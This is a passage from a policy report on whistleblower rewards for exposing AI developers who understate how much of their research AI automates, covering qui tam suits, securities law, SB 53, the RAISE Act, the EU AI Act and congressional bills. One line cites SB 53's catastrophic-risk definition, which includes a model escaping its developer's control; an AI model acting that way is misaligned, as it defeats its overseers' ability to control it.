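Only the first relator to file can bring a given claim, and the Act generally bars suits that repeat public allegations or duplicate a case the government is already pursuing. Relators cannot represent themselves, so each needs a lawyer willing to take the case. A hostile government may still be able to stop a relator, because the Justice Department can seek to have a suit dismissed. But the department has to ask a judge to do so, while an agency can neglect a tip without explaining why.

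### Joined and declined cases

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, the latest year with published figures. The table comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, which counts court judgments as recoveries even if defendants have not yet paid them.

| Fiscal year | Qui tam suits filed | Recoveries, joined cases | Recoveries, declined cases | Awards to relators |
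|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 598 | $1.21 billion | $0.48 billion | $264 million |
| 2022 | 660 | $0.81 billion | $1.20 billion | $500 million |
| 2023 | 712 | $2.03 billion | $0.50 billion | $486 million |
| 2024 | 980 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion | $479 million |
| 2025 | 1,297 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion | $330 million |

The 2025 figure for cases the government declined to join overstates how well relators do on their own. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from a group that represents whistleblowers' lawyers, attributes most of it to two judgments under appeal: $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Without them, declined cases brought in about $0.4 billion. Relators receive a share only of what the government collects, which is why awards fell in a record year. Since 1986, cases the government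 joined have accounted for 87 percent of the $61 billion in qui tam recoveries.

Suits that the Justice Department joins succeed far more often than those it declines. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) uses department data on 5,967 completed suits filed up to 2012. The department had joined 27.5 percent of them, and 92 percent of those ended in the government's favour. The overall success rate was 32 percent, which implies that slightly less than 10 percent of the declined suits succeeded.

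Relators get a larger percentage when they go on alone, but not enough to make up for those odds. If $100 million could be recovered, a relator could expect about $18 million on average from a joined case, at a 20 percent share, and less than $3 million from a declined one, at 30 percent. Some of the gap must exist because the department chooses the strongest cases, so joining a weak suit would not raise its chances to 92 percent. Still, an engineer who expected the government to stay out would have to plan around something like the lower figure. The right to sue alone is useful protection against an inactive regulator, but most of the money has come from cases the government joined.

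### What the suits saved Medicare

Leder-Luis also made the most ambitious attempt to measure whether the suits deter fraud, using data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for disabled people and people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays hospitals and doctors according to what they report. A regulator receiving automation reports would also rely on what AI developers report, but it would lack the detailed payment records that can reveal a change in behaviour in Medicare.

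The study covers four groups of suits, each about one kind of alleged fraud. For each group, Leder-Luis built a comparison from other Medicare spending, or from other hospitals, that had grown similarly before the first suit. Because suspicious billing often grows unusually fast, the method could also use spending that had followed the same path a few years earlier or later. The estimated saving is the gap between actual spending and the comparison over the five years after the first suit, discounted at 10 percent a year.

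| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflated their costs to collect extra "outlier" payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| A manufacturer promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a spinal procedure that didn't require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

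The savings total $18.9 billion, while the settlements total $1.9 billion. By comparison, the federal government spent at most $108.5 million on all health-care qui tam suits in 2018. Leder-Luis estimates that the private legal costs of that year's suits were very roughly the same.

However, 92 percent of the estimated saving comes from the outlier payments. The formula that hospitals had exploited applied only until 2004, little more than a year after the first suit, so the rule change may explain part of the fall in those payments. The other three groups together saved about $1.5 billion against nearly $1 billion in settlements, which is still a good return but a much smaller one. If spending on all four types had stayed flat without the suits, the total saving would have been $5.6 billion. The Botox suits saved nothing because the government approved the drug for migraine about two months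 after the settlement, so doctors could keep using it.

These were also some of the largest successful cases, covering about 7 percent of health-care settlements, so they are weak evidence about a typical suit. Medicare was also auditing hospitals throughout, and its main programme of audits and medical reviews had $809 million in 2018. Leder-Luis did not estimate what would happen without the existing system of enforcement. The result therefore supports adding whistleblower suits to audits more than replacing audits with them.

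Outlier payments fell by more than half across all hospitals after the suits, although the government had settled with only some of them. Other hospitals apparently changed their behaviour when they saw what had happened. This is encouraging for a regulator with a single good case, because the few leading AI developers would surely read a judgment against a competitor closely.

### Do larger rewards bring more cases?

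Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied who exposed 216 frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Qui tam suits are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. In the version of the paper published in 2010, employees exposed 41 percent of health-care frauds and 14 percent of frauds in other industries.

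This large difference fits the idea that money brings employees forward. But the percentages imply that only about a tenth of the frauds were in health care, perhaps 20 or 25 cases, so a few more or fewer whistleblowers would have changed the result noticeably. Health-care staff may also find fraud easier to recognise, or feel more strongly about it when patients are involved.

Dey and colleagues compared courts rather than industries. The United States has 12 regional appeals courts, whose rulings bind the lower courts in their regions. Three of these rulings made suits more rewarding for relators, but only in the regions they covered. In 2002, for example, one court decided that damages could exceed the amount in the relator's original complaint. Dey and colleagues examined 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012 and compared changes in the affected courts with changes elsewhere.

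After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The share of suits that the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. Investigations lasted 36.5 percent longer, which the researchers take as a sign that the department found the new information worth pursuing. Employees were no less likely to report internally before suing.

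The extra suits therefore seem to have been at least as good as the usual ones. But the increase is modest, and a relator can sue wherever the defendant does business, so some relators might have chosen a more favorable court. Dey and colleagues looked for a matching fall in suits in other courts and did not find one.

Nguyen used differences in incentives between states and reached a less favourable result. Higher incentives made cases longer but did not increase the number of suits or improve their overall quality. The other study also found longer cases, but Nguyen's result suggests that length may be a poor measure of quality. A government designing a programme for automation reports could reasonably expect larger awards to bring in some more good cases, but not in proportion to the extra money.

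### What happens to relators

Dey and colleagues also tracked what happened to up to 1,168 employees who had sued. According to the employees' own complaints, companies mostly ignored the problem when told about it, and opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases. More than a third of the employees said they had lost their jobs, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

The longer-term results were milder. One, five and ten years after they sued, whistleblowers had annual incomes 7.3 to 8.6 percent (about $5,500 to $6,500) lower than those of similar colleagues. The expected award was about $140,000, enough to cover a $6,500 annual loss for 21 years. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

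The income figures are indirect, because the researchers could not see anyone's pay. They used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, which would not show a large drop in income if the person stayed in the same house. It would also not show the loss of unvested shares, which is the main financial risk for many staff at AI developers. An expected award of $140,000 would cover 7 percent of the $2 million in equity that the engineer in the earlier example could lose.

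Awards under the Act also vary widely, so the average is misleading. In the successful suits that Leder-Luis studied, the mean award was almost $3 million and the median about $229,000. Most relators therefore receive far less than one would expect from the cases in the news.

Even large awards can leave relators dissatisfied. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 relators from 17 cases against drug companies. Their median award after legal fees and taxes was $3 million, and the largest was $42 million. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies they sued, 18 described pressure from their employer, at least eight described devastating financial consequences, and only two still worked in the industry. Thirteen of the 26 relators reported stress-related health problems. Most thought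 the money had not been worth it, although 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

Every whistleblower Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said the award had not been their motive. As the researchers acknowledge, people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they did it for the money. But only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others decided to file after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them. An award can still matter in these cases because it gives a lawyer a reason to spend years representing a client who could not pay by the hour.

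Sixteen of the 22 insiders noticed the wrongdoing after starting at a new company or moving to a new position, which suggests that people are more likely to question a practice before they get used to it. At an AI developer, a new analyst might ask why the script leaves out subagents when everyone else has stopped thinking about it. Four relators said that someone had tried to win them over, in some cases with a promotion or money, so attempts to buy an insider's silence are a real possibility.

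The Justice Department joined all 17 cases, and all of them ended in a recovery. Relators who lost presumably had worse experiences and no award to compensate for them.

### Weak suits, slow cases and lawyers' choices

Business groups argue that large awards encourage poor suits and draw employees away from internal reporting. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (Hutt and Dolinsky 2011), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, recommended a cap on awards and an incentive to use company compliance programmes first. The low success rate of qui tam suits gives some support to the claim that awards encourage poor ones. But the success rate is an imperfect measure of merit, because relators drop some sound cases that cost too much to pursue and some defendants pay to settle weak ones.

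The evidence on internal reporting is mixed. Of the 22 insiders in Kesselheim's study, 18 first tried to fix the problem inside the company. But *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos 2019), an earlier version of the study of appeals-court rulings, found that relators had reported internally in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate. A rule requiring internal reporting first would therefore do the most harm at badly governed companies, where whistleblowers are most needed.

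TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department appears to attribute some of the recent growth in suits to "data miners", outsiders who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. Data miners could do little with confidential reports about automated research, because they would have no public data to search. A reward programme for these reports would therefore avoid their weak suits, but would also miss any good ones.

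Delay is a more serious problem. The median suit in Leder-Luis's data took 920 days from filing to closure, and the drug cases took 4.9 years on average. A developer that reports every quarter would file ten more reports during the median suit. Because the relator gives the government the evidence at the start, a regulator could learn the true figure long before a court confirmed it. But openly acting on that figure might reveal the sealed suit to the developer.

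The way the Act calculates awards can also make relators slower to file. Leder-Luis notes that an award grows with the government's losses, so a relator has a reason to let the fraud continue, though anyone who waits may lose the claim to a colleague who files first. If only one analyst at a developer knows both the reported ratio and the true one, there may be no colleague who could file first.

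The need to find a lawyer filters out some weak suits, because lawyers who take a share of the award lose money when a case fails, but it also filters out small ones. Leder-Luis models the decision to sue much like an insider's decision to send a tip, but adds the lawyer's costs to the harm to the relator's career. Suppose the legal costs alone are $244,000, twice the median cost of a malpractice suit in a survey that Leder-Luis cites. With a 10 percent chance of success and a 30 percent share, the recovery would have to exceed $8.1 million for the suit to be worth bringing. With the same share, a suit over a $1 million penalty would need a chance of success above 81 percent. A case that depended on the definition of an agent-hour would need expert witnesses and could easily cost several times as much.

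### The constitutional challenge

A court could also strike down the whole arrangement. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, brought a qui tam suit against her employer and other health-care companies. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the Act's qui tam provisions violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. She reasoned that relators exercise government power without having been properly appointed. No court had ruled this way before, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, and the judge drew on doubts three Supreme Court justices had expressed in an earlier case.

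On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, unanimously overturned the decision. It held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing" position (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to Judge Mizelle to consider two other constitutional objections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). One is based on the president's executive power, and the other on the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The Third Circuit, another appeals court, heard arguments in March 2026 in a challenge to the $1.64 billion Janssen judgment. Cleary Gottlieb expects more challenges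 because three Supreme Court justices have invited them (*Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*). The Supreme Court takes a case if four justices agree to hear it.

Relators can still sue for now, but a legislature that gave AI whistleblowers the same right would be relying on a kind of suit that the Supreme Court might restrict within a few years. An SEC-style award is safer in this respect because the informant only provides information and a government agency brings the case. A law could include both and state that the awards for tips survive if a court strikes down the right to sue.

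### When the government has lost no money

The False Claims Act exists to recover government money. It penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or avoids paying a debt to the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. A developer that understates its research automation to a regulator has usually done neither, so the Act would not cover an ordinary false report, however dangerous it was. Federal contracts may create exceptions.

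Even if the Act did apply, the award would be very small. Damages are three times the government's loss, which here is zero, so the developer would owe only the penalty for each false claim. When Kesselheim and colleagues wrote, that penalty was $5,500 to $11,000. At those rates, four false quarterly reports would cost a developer at most $44,000, of which the relator could receive at most $13,200. Penalties have since risen with inflation, but they remain far too low to compensate an engineer for $2 million of equity.

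Leder-Luis identifies a similar gap in Medicare. A small fraud that would otherwise continue for decades may be worth stopping, but no relator will sue because the award depends on past losses. A false automation report is an extreme case, since the past loss may be zero and the harm comes from what the government fails to prepare for.

A new law could keep private suits but base what developers owe on a penalty for each false report, either fixed or tied to revenue, instead of on the government's loss. Developers would probably challenge a large penalty. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to the Act's triple damages, and a $680 million penalty would be harder to defend if the government could not show any loss. Private suits would also bring confidential reports into open court, so the law would need rules for keeping trade secrets and security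 details sealed after the rest of the case became public.

Leder-Luis suggests another basis for payment, a share of the savings that follow a suit. Medicare's payment records make those savings roughly measurable. A regulator of automation reports might see a comparable effect if one developer lost a suit for leaving out subagents and two others then raised their reported ratios. That would be good evidence of deterrence, but the regulator would have no obvious way to convert it into a dollar amount and pay the relator a share.

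## Finding a law under which an award can be paid

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An engineer who finds a false automation report has a similar problem. No US law yet requires developers to report how much of their research AI does, so a false figure is illegal only if it breaks some other law.

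Two existing laws, one on securities and one on false claims, provide for whistleblower awards, but they cover developers' reports about automated research only incidentally. The newer AI laws are more closely related to these reports but don't provide for awards.

### Statements to investors

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and its size. A 10 percent chance that safety precautions will cost a developer $5 billion could therefore matter to investors about as much as a sure loss of $500 million, though judges do not apply the test as a formula.

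Statements about research automation can pass this test, because a developer's value depends heavily on how quickly it can improve its models and how many expensive researchers it will need to do so. Precision matters here too. Courts dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on, but an investor could use a stated ratio in a valuation.

The rule also applies to private companies, since they sell shares too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were making them by hand. He had raised more than $40 million, and prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero. The case concerned a product rather than research, but it shows that the government will treat a false automation rate as securities fraud. The National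 Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions only public and SEC-registered companies when it describes how securities law could help AI staff, but the anti-fraud rule covers more companies than that.

Nate's founder allegedly overstated automation, and overstatement is what the investor route catches most easily. A developer that understates its automation to a regulator may have told investors nothing false. There are two ways in which it might still have broken securities law:

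- It might have assured investors that it complies with its legal duties or its own safety policy, when the true figure shows that it doesn't.
- It might have bought shares back from staff while hiding how well its research was going. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, for buying employees' shares at prices it knew were too low.

Developers' staff often hold shares and sometimes sell them through company-organised sales, so the second possibility is more likely than it sounds. But securities law will usually not cover a confidential automation report that no investor sees, even if the report is false.

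### What Anthropic's filing changes

Anthropic said in its November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. Because the filing was written for investors, an insider could take evidence to the SEC and be eligible for an award if the statement were false. If Anthropic had made the same statement in a blog post, the insider would have had to argue that investors relied on it.

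A company that warns something "may" happen can still be sued for misleading investors if it knows it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that warned of possible security problems when Google had already discovered one. Similarly, a developer could mislead investors by warning that it may soon cross a threshold after concluding that it already has.

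The best evidence for such a tip would be an internal document, dated before the filing, that records the conclusion. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has one. Cotra's view that the company had already crossed the threshold would not be enough, because crossing it depends on a judgement about what caused the acceleration. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. An employee who knew that the company had discarded its own contrary estimate would therefore have something worth reporting.

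The possible sanctions are large, because the SEC can recover what a company gained from a fraud and add a penalty as large as the gain. Lawyers would dispute for years how much of a funding round came from one sentence on research automation, but even a $100 million settlement would produce an award of $10 million to $30 million, more than enough to cover the $2 million of equity in the earlier example.

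### Certifications in federal contracts

An automation report can also come under the False Claims Act if the developer sells to the government. Suppose an agency buys access to a model and the contract requires the developer to certify that its automation reports are accurate. If the developer knows they are inaccurate, each invoice it sends could be a false claim.

The closest precedent is probably a case about cybersecurity scores. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported in 2021 that it scored 104 for compliance with federal security standards, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142, but it did not correct the figure for nearly a year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the relator received $851,000. Like an automation report, the score was a figure the company calculated about itself, and an internal document contradicted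 it.

A relator also has to show that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), about a clinic that billed the government for mental health care by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a company can commit fraud by requesting payment while hiding that it has broken an important requirement, but it called the test of importance "demanding". Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself prove that it is important. If an agency knows that a contractor has broken a requirement and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that it was unimportant.

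This last point could cause trouble in AI contracts, because few companies supply the most capable models. An agency that learns of a false automation report may keep paying because its staff need the model, and the developer's lawyers would then cite every payment. The agency could strengthen a future case by stating in the contract why it needs the figures, such as to decide whether the model requires extra security testing. It would also have to withhold payment when a developer failed to supply the figures.

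The other difficulty is that damages depend on what the government lost. On a $200 million contract, a court might decide that the false certification made the model worth 2 percent less. The loss would be $4 million, the triple damages $12 million and the relator's share between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. But the court might also decide that the model worked as promised and the government lost nothing. Some contracts are also tiny. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered products to federal agencies for $1, so triple damages based on the full price would be $3. The relator's reward would then depend on the penalty for each false claim, which was about $14,000 to $29,000 in 2025.

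### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
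- publish a report when they release a new model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months

The quarterly summary is the closest thing in the law to an automation report, because developers use models internally to do research. However, the summary has to cover risk, which a developer can describe without giving a figure for how much of its research is automated.

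SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

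The hypothetical developer that reported 2 agent-workdays for every human workday, when its logs showed 4, might well have broken SB 53. Its safety policy required new precautions above a ratio of 3. If that policy is part of its published framework, any claim to follow the framework would be false. A developer without such a threshold could misstate the same ratio without saying anything about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would probably not apply. Developers write their own frameworks, so they partly decide which of their figures the law covers.

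SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. It provides no awards for whistleblowers. If the state added an award of 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, a whistleblower could receive at most $100,000 to $300,000 for a single violation, while the engineer could lose $2 million of equity. Four false quarterly summaries might count as four violations, but 30 percent of $4 million is still only $1.2 million.

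The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The analyst who calculates the agent ratio would probably not qualify. However, California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of law, so the analyst would have some protection if the false ratio broke SB 53. The analyst would have much less protection for reporting a practice that was dangerous but lawful.

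### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. The act offers no award. If it offered 30 percent, the award on a $3 million penalty would be $900,000, but the engineer in the earlier calculation needed a penalty of $13.3 million.

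The European Union's AI Act allows sanctions of the right size. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

The Act does not require regular reports on automation either. But the Commission can demand the information it needs to check whether a developer is complying, and can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could therefore ask a developer how much of its safety testing AI systems carry out without human review, and fine it for a false answer. The question would have to relate to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models.

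Since the same date, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and shareholders, but an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would find it hard to use. The directive does not provide for awards. An award of even 1 percent of a $600 million fine would be $6 million.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second category could cover reports about research automation that breaks no law, if the employee could point to a specific danger. The bill does not provide for awards. According to the National Whistleblower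 Center, Congress usually creates awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. It went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

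In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House proposal with real penalties, for public comment. It would require large developers to publish risk frameworks and have licensed outside organisations audit them twice a year. A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, about catastrophic risk in the report it publishes when it releases a model. The draft protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law, which is narrower than the Senate bill's definition. But it also protects the disclosures listed in the whistleblower law for federal employees, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

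The maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues counts separately. After 14 days, the sanction could exceed the $13.3 million needed to bring a risk-neutral engineer forward. After 100 days, it could reach $100 million, enough to deter a lie worth $50 million if the detection probability is one half.

It is debatable whether a false statement is a violation that continues from day to day. The government would argue that the violation lasts until the developer corrects the report, while the developer would argue that it made the statement once, on the day of publication, and owes at most $1 million. Adding one sentence to the law could settle the question, and would help an award programme more than a large increase in the daily maximum.

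On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the daily penalties and extends the ban on false statements to every subject a model's release report must cover. It also requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The bill tracker LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the Senate bill, it lapses in January.

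The bans on false statements in both House texts apply to the public report that accompanies a model's release, but not to the confidential submissions about internal use, where automation reports would fall. A developer might use a powerful model for months to speed up its own research before releasing it, or never release it. During that time, the confidential summary would be the government's main source of information. The general federal law against knowingly lying to the government would apply to that summary, but it is a criminal law and pays no award to the person who exposes the lie.

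The House draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California and New York would probably argue that parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive, because the draft makes exceptions for general laws and for rules about what happens once a model is released. If a state added awards to its AI law now, Congress might soon override it, and an insider would have to consider that risk before relying on the award.

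### An award that the Senate has already passed

Congress has come closer to paying whistleblowers in a related field, export controls. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who expose illegal exports, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. People who volunteer original information would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), on the law firm site whistleblower.law. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, says that violators' penalties would fund the awards and that the bill is modelled on the SEC's programme.

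The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to a press release from the office of Senator Mark Warner, one of its sponsors. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to the tracker Congress Docket, and the Senate's version was still waiting in the House in June. It too will lapse in January unless the House acts.

The bill would not cover false automation reports, but no senator objected to paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, at least when the wrongdoing involves China. Export law also suits awards unusually well because the civil penalty can be twice the value of the illegal sale. An illegal sale of $100 million could bring a $200 million penalty and an award of $20 million to $60 million.

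Outsiders sometimes discover export violations without insiders' help. Lawfare describes how the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei chip appeared to have come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which then reported the violation to the US authorities. By then, millions of chips had been shipped. A false automation ratio leaves no physical object for an outside laboratory to take apart, so the case for paying insiders is stronger for automation ratios than for chips.

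### The routes compared

| Route | What counts as a violation | Maximum sanction | Award | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities law | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Return of gains, plus a penalty as large as the gain | 10–30 percent, if sanctions exceed $1 million | Most people with original information; limits for compliance and audit staff | In force |
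| False Claims Act | A knowingly false claim for federal money, including one that rests on a false certification | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim | 15–30 percent | Almost anyone who knows of the fraud and can find a lawyer | In force; constitutional challenges continue |
| California's SB 53 | A materially false statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | $1 million per violation | None | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; other employees under general labour law | In force |
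| New York's RAISE Act | A false statement or missing report | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Workers under general labour law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a duty, or a misleading answer to the Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Employees, former employees, contractors and others | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Retaliation against someone who reports an AI violation or danger | Double back pay and damages, paid to the employee | None | Employees, former employees and contractors | Senate bill; lapses in January 2027 |
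| Great American AI Act | A knowingly false statement in a model's release report | $1 million per violation per day | None | Employees, former employees and contractors | Draft; the FRONTIER Act, based on part of it, lapses in January 2027 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | An illegal export | Twice the value of the sale, or a fixed sum if higher | 10–30 percent | People who volunteer original information | Passed the Senate; lapses in January 2027 |

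An insider with evidence today should probably ask a lawyer about securities law first. Whistleblowers already receive awards under it, it covers private developers, and Anthropic's filing contains a clear statement it can apply to. But none of the laws in the table offers a dependable award for exposing an understated figure in a confidential report.

### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a single office to receive and investigate tips from across the AI industry. They cite only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical. To gather evidence about what real whistleblowers did, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known cases and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each.

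At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27 percent of cases. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so the second figure doesn't show that awards matter little. The cases don't show that awards work either, and Beri and Baker rely on economic models, experiments and the SEC's record to show that.

They recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the sanction. They suggest a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the sanctions are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. They also want sanctions to exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. The office would need enough staff to process tips properly, and it would publicise itself through press releases and perhaps compulsory training at AI companies.

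Their most useful idea for automation reports is a service that would help potential whistleblowers decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. An engineer who sees a ratio of 4 on a dashboard may not know whether the official definition excludes subagents. An adviser who knew the rules could tell the engineer which document to look for, or explain that the report was accurate. This would spare the engineer a pointless risk and save the office from handling a false tip.

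Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what distinguishes them from people who stayed silent or weren't believed. The timing is still informative. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. That is fairly quick for a fraud that lasts a decade, but a developer that reports every quarter could file four false reports in a year.

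Beri and Baker also warn against introducing very high sanctions and awards all at once, because companies might resist audits and other rules in response. They suggest an office could start with a few laws and add more. This would suit automation reports, since an office could begin with figures that records can clearly contradict, such as the division of computing power. But it would first need at least one law that makes reporting a false figure a violation.

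### The clauses a statute would need

A law that pays for proof of false automation reports needs at least four clauses. Congress could adapt most of the wording from existing bills.

1. A duty to report. Large developers would send the regulator specified figures every quarter, using definitions that the regulator sets. The FRONTIER Act already includes a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, so an amendment could add the figures to it.
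2. A sanction for falsehood. It would apply to confidential reports as well as public ones, and each day until the developer corrects a false figure would count as a separate violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith would stay exempt, as they are in SB 53 and both House texts.
3. An award. The regulator would have to pay a fixed percentage range of whatever the government collects because of the tip, including money that another agency collects for the same falsehood.
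4. A source of funds. Penalties normally go to the Treasury, and an agency cannot spend them without permission from Congress. The statute would therefore have to create a fund, as the securities laws do for the SEC.

The fund would start empty, which is awkward for a programme that may produce only one case every few years. Fees could fill it, because the House draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation charge large developers to cover its costs. If Congress counted awards as one of those costs, five developers paying $2 million each would provide $10 million a year. That would cover two guaranteed awards of $4 million each, the amount that made reporting worthwhile for the engineer, even if the government had collected no penalties yet.

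In the invented case, the developer reports a ratio of 2, and a month later the analyst sends the regulator the logs, the script and the official definition. The developer corrects the figure 90 days after filing it. With a penalty of $1 million a day, the developer could owe up to $90 million, and the analyst could receive between $9 million and $27 million. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer could owe $1 million on the same evidence, and the analyst would receive nothing.

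Congress would also have to consider what happens to awards when the law expires. The House draft's reporting rules would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, and large developers could take the first year to publish their risk frameworks. A case about a false report could easily outlast the law. Federal law generally preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary statute expires, but an insider would want the same certainty about the award. Congress could remove one more reason to stay silent in the final year by stating in the law that the right to an award survives the law's expiry.

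## Making it safe enough for staff to report

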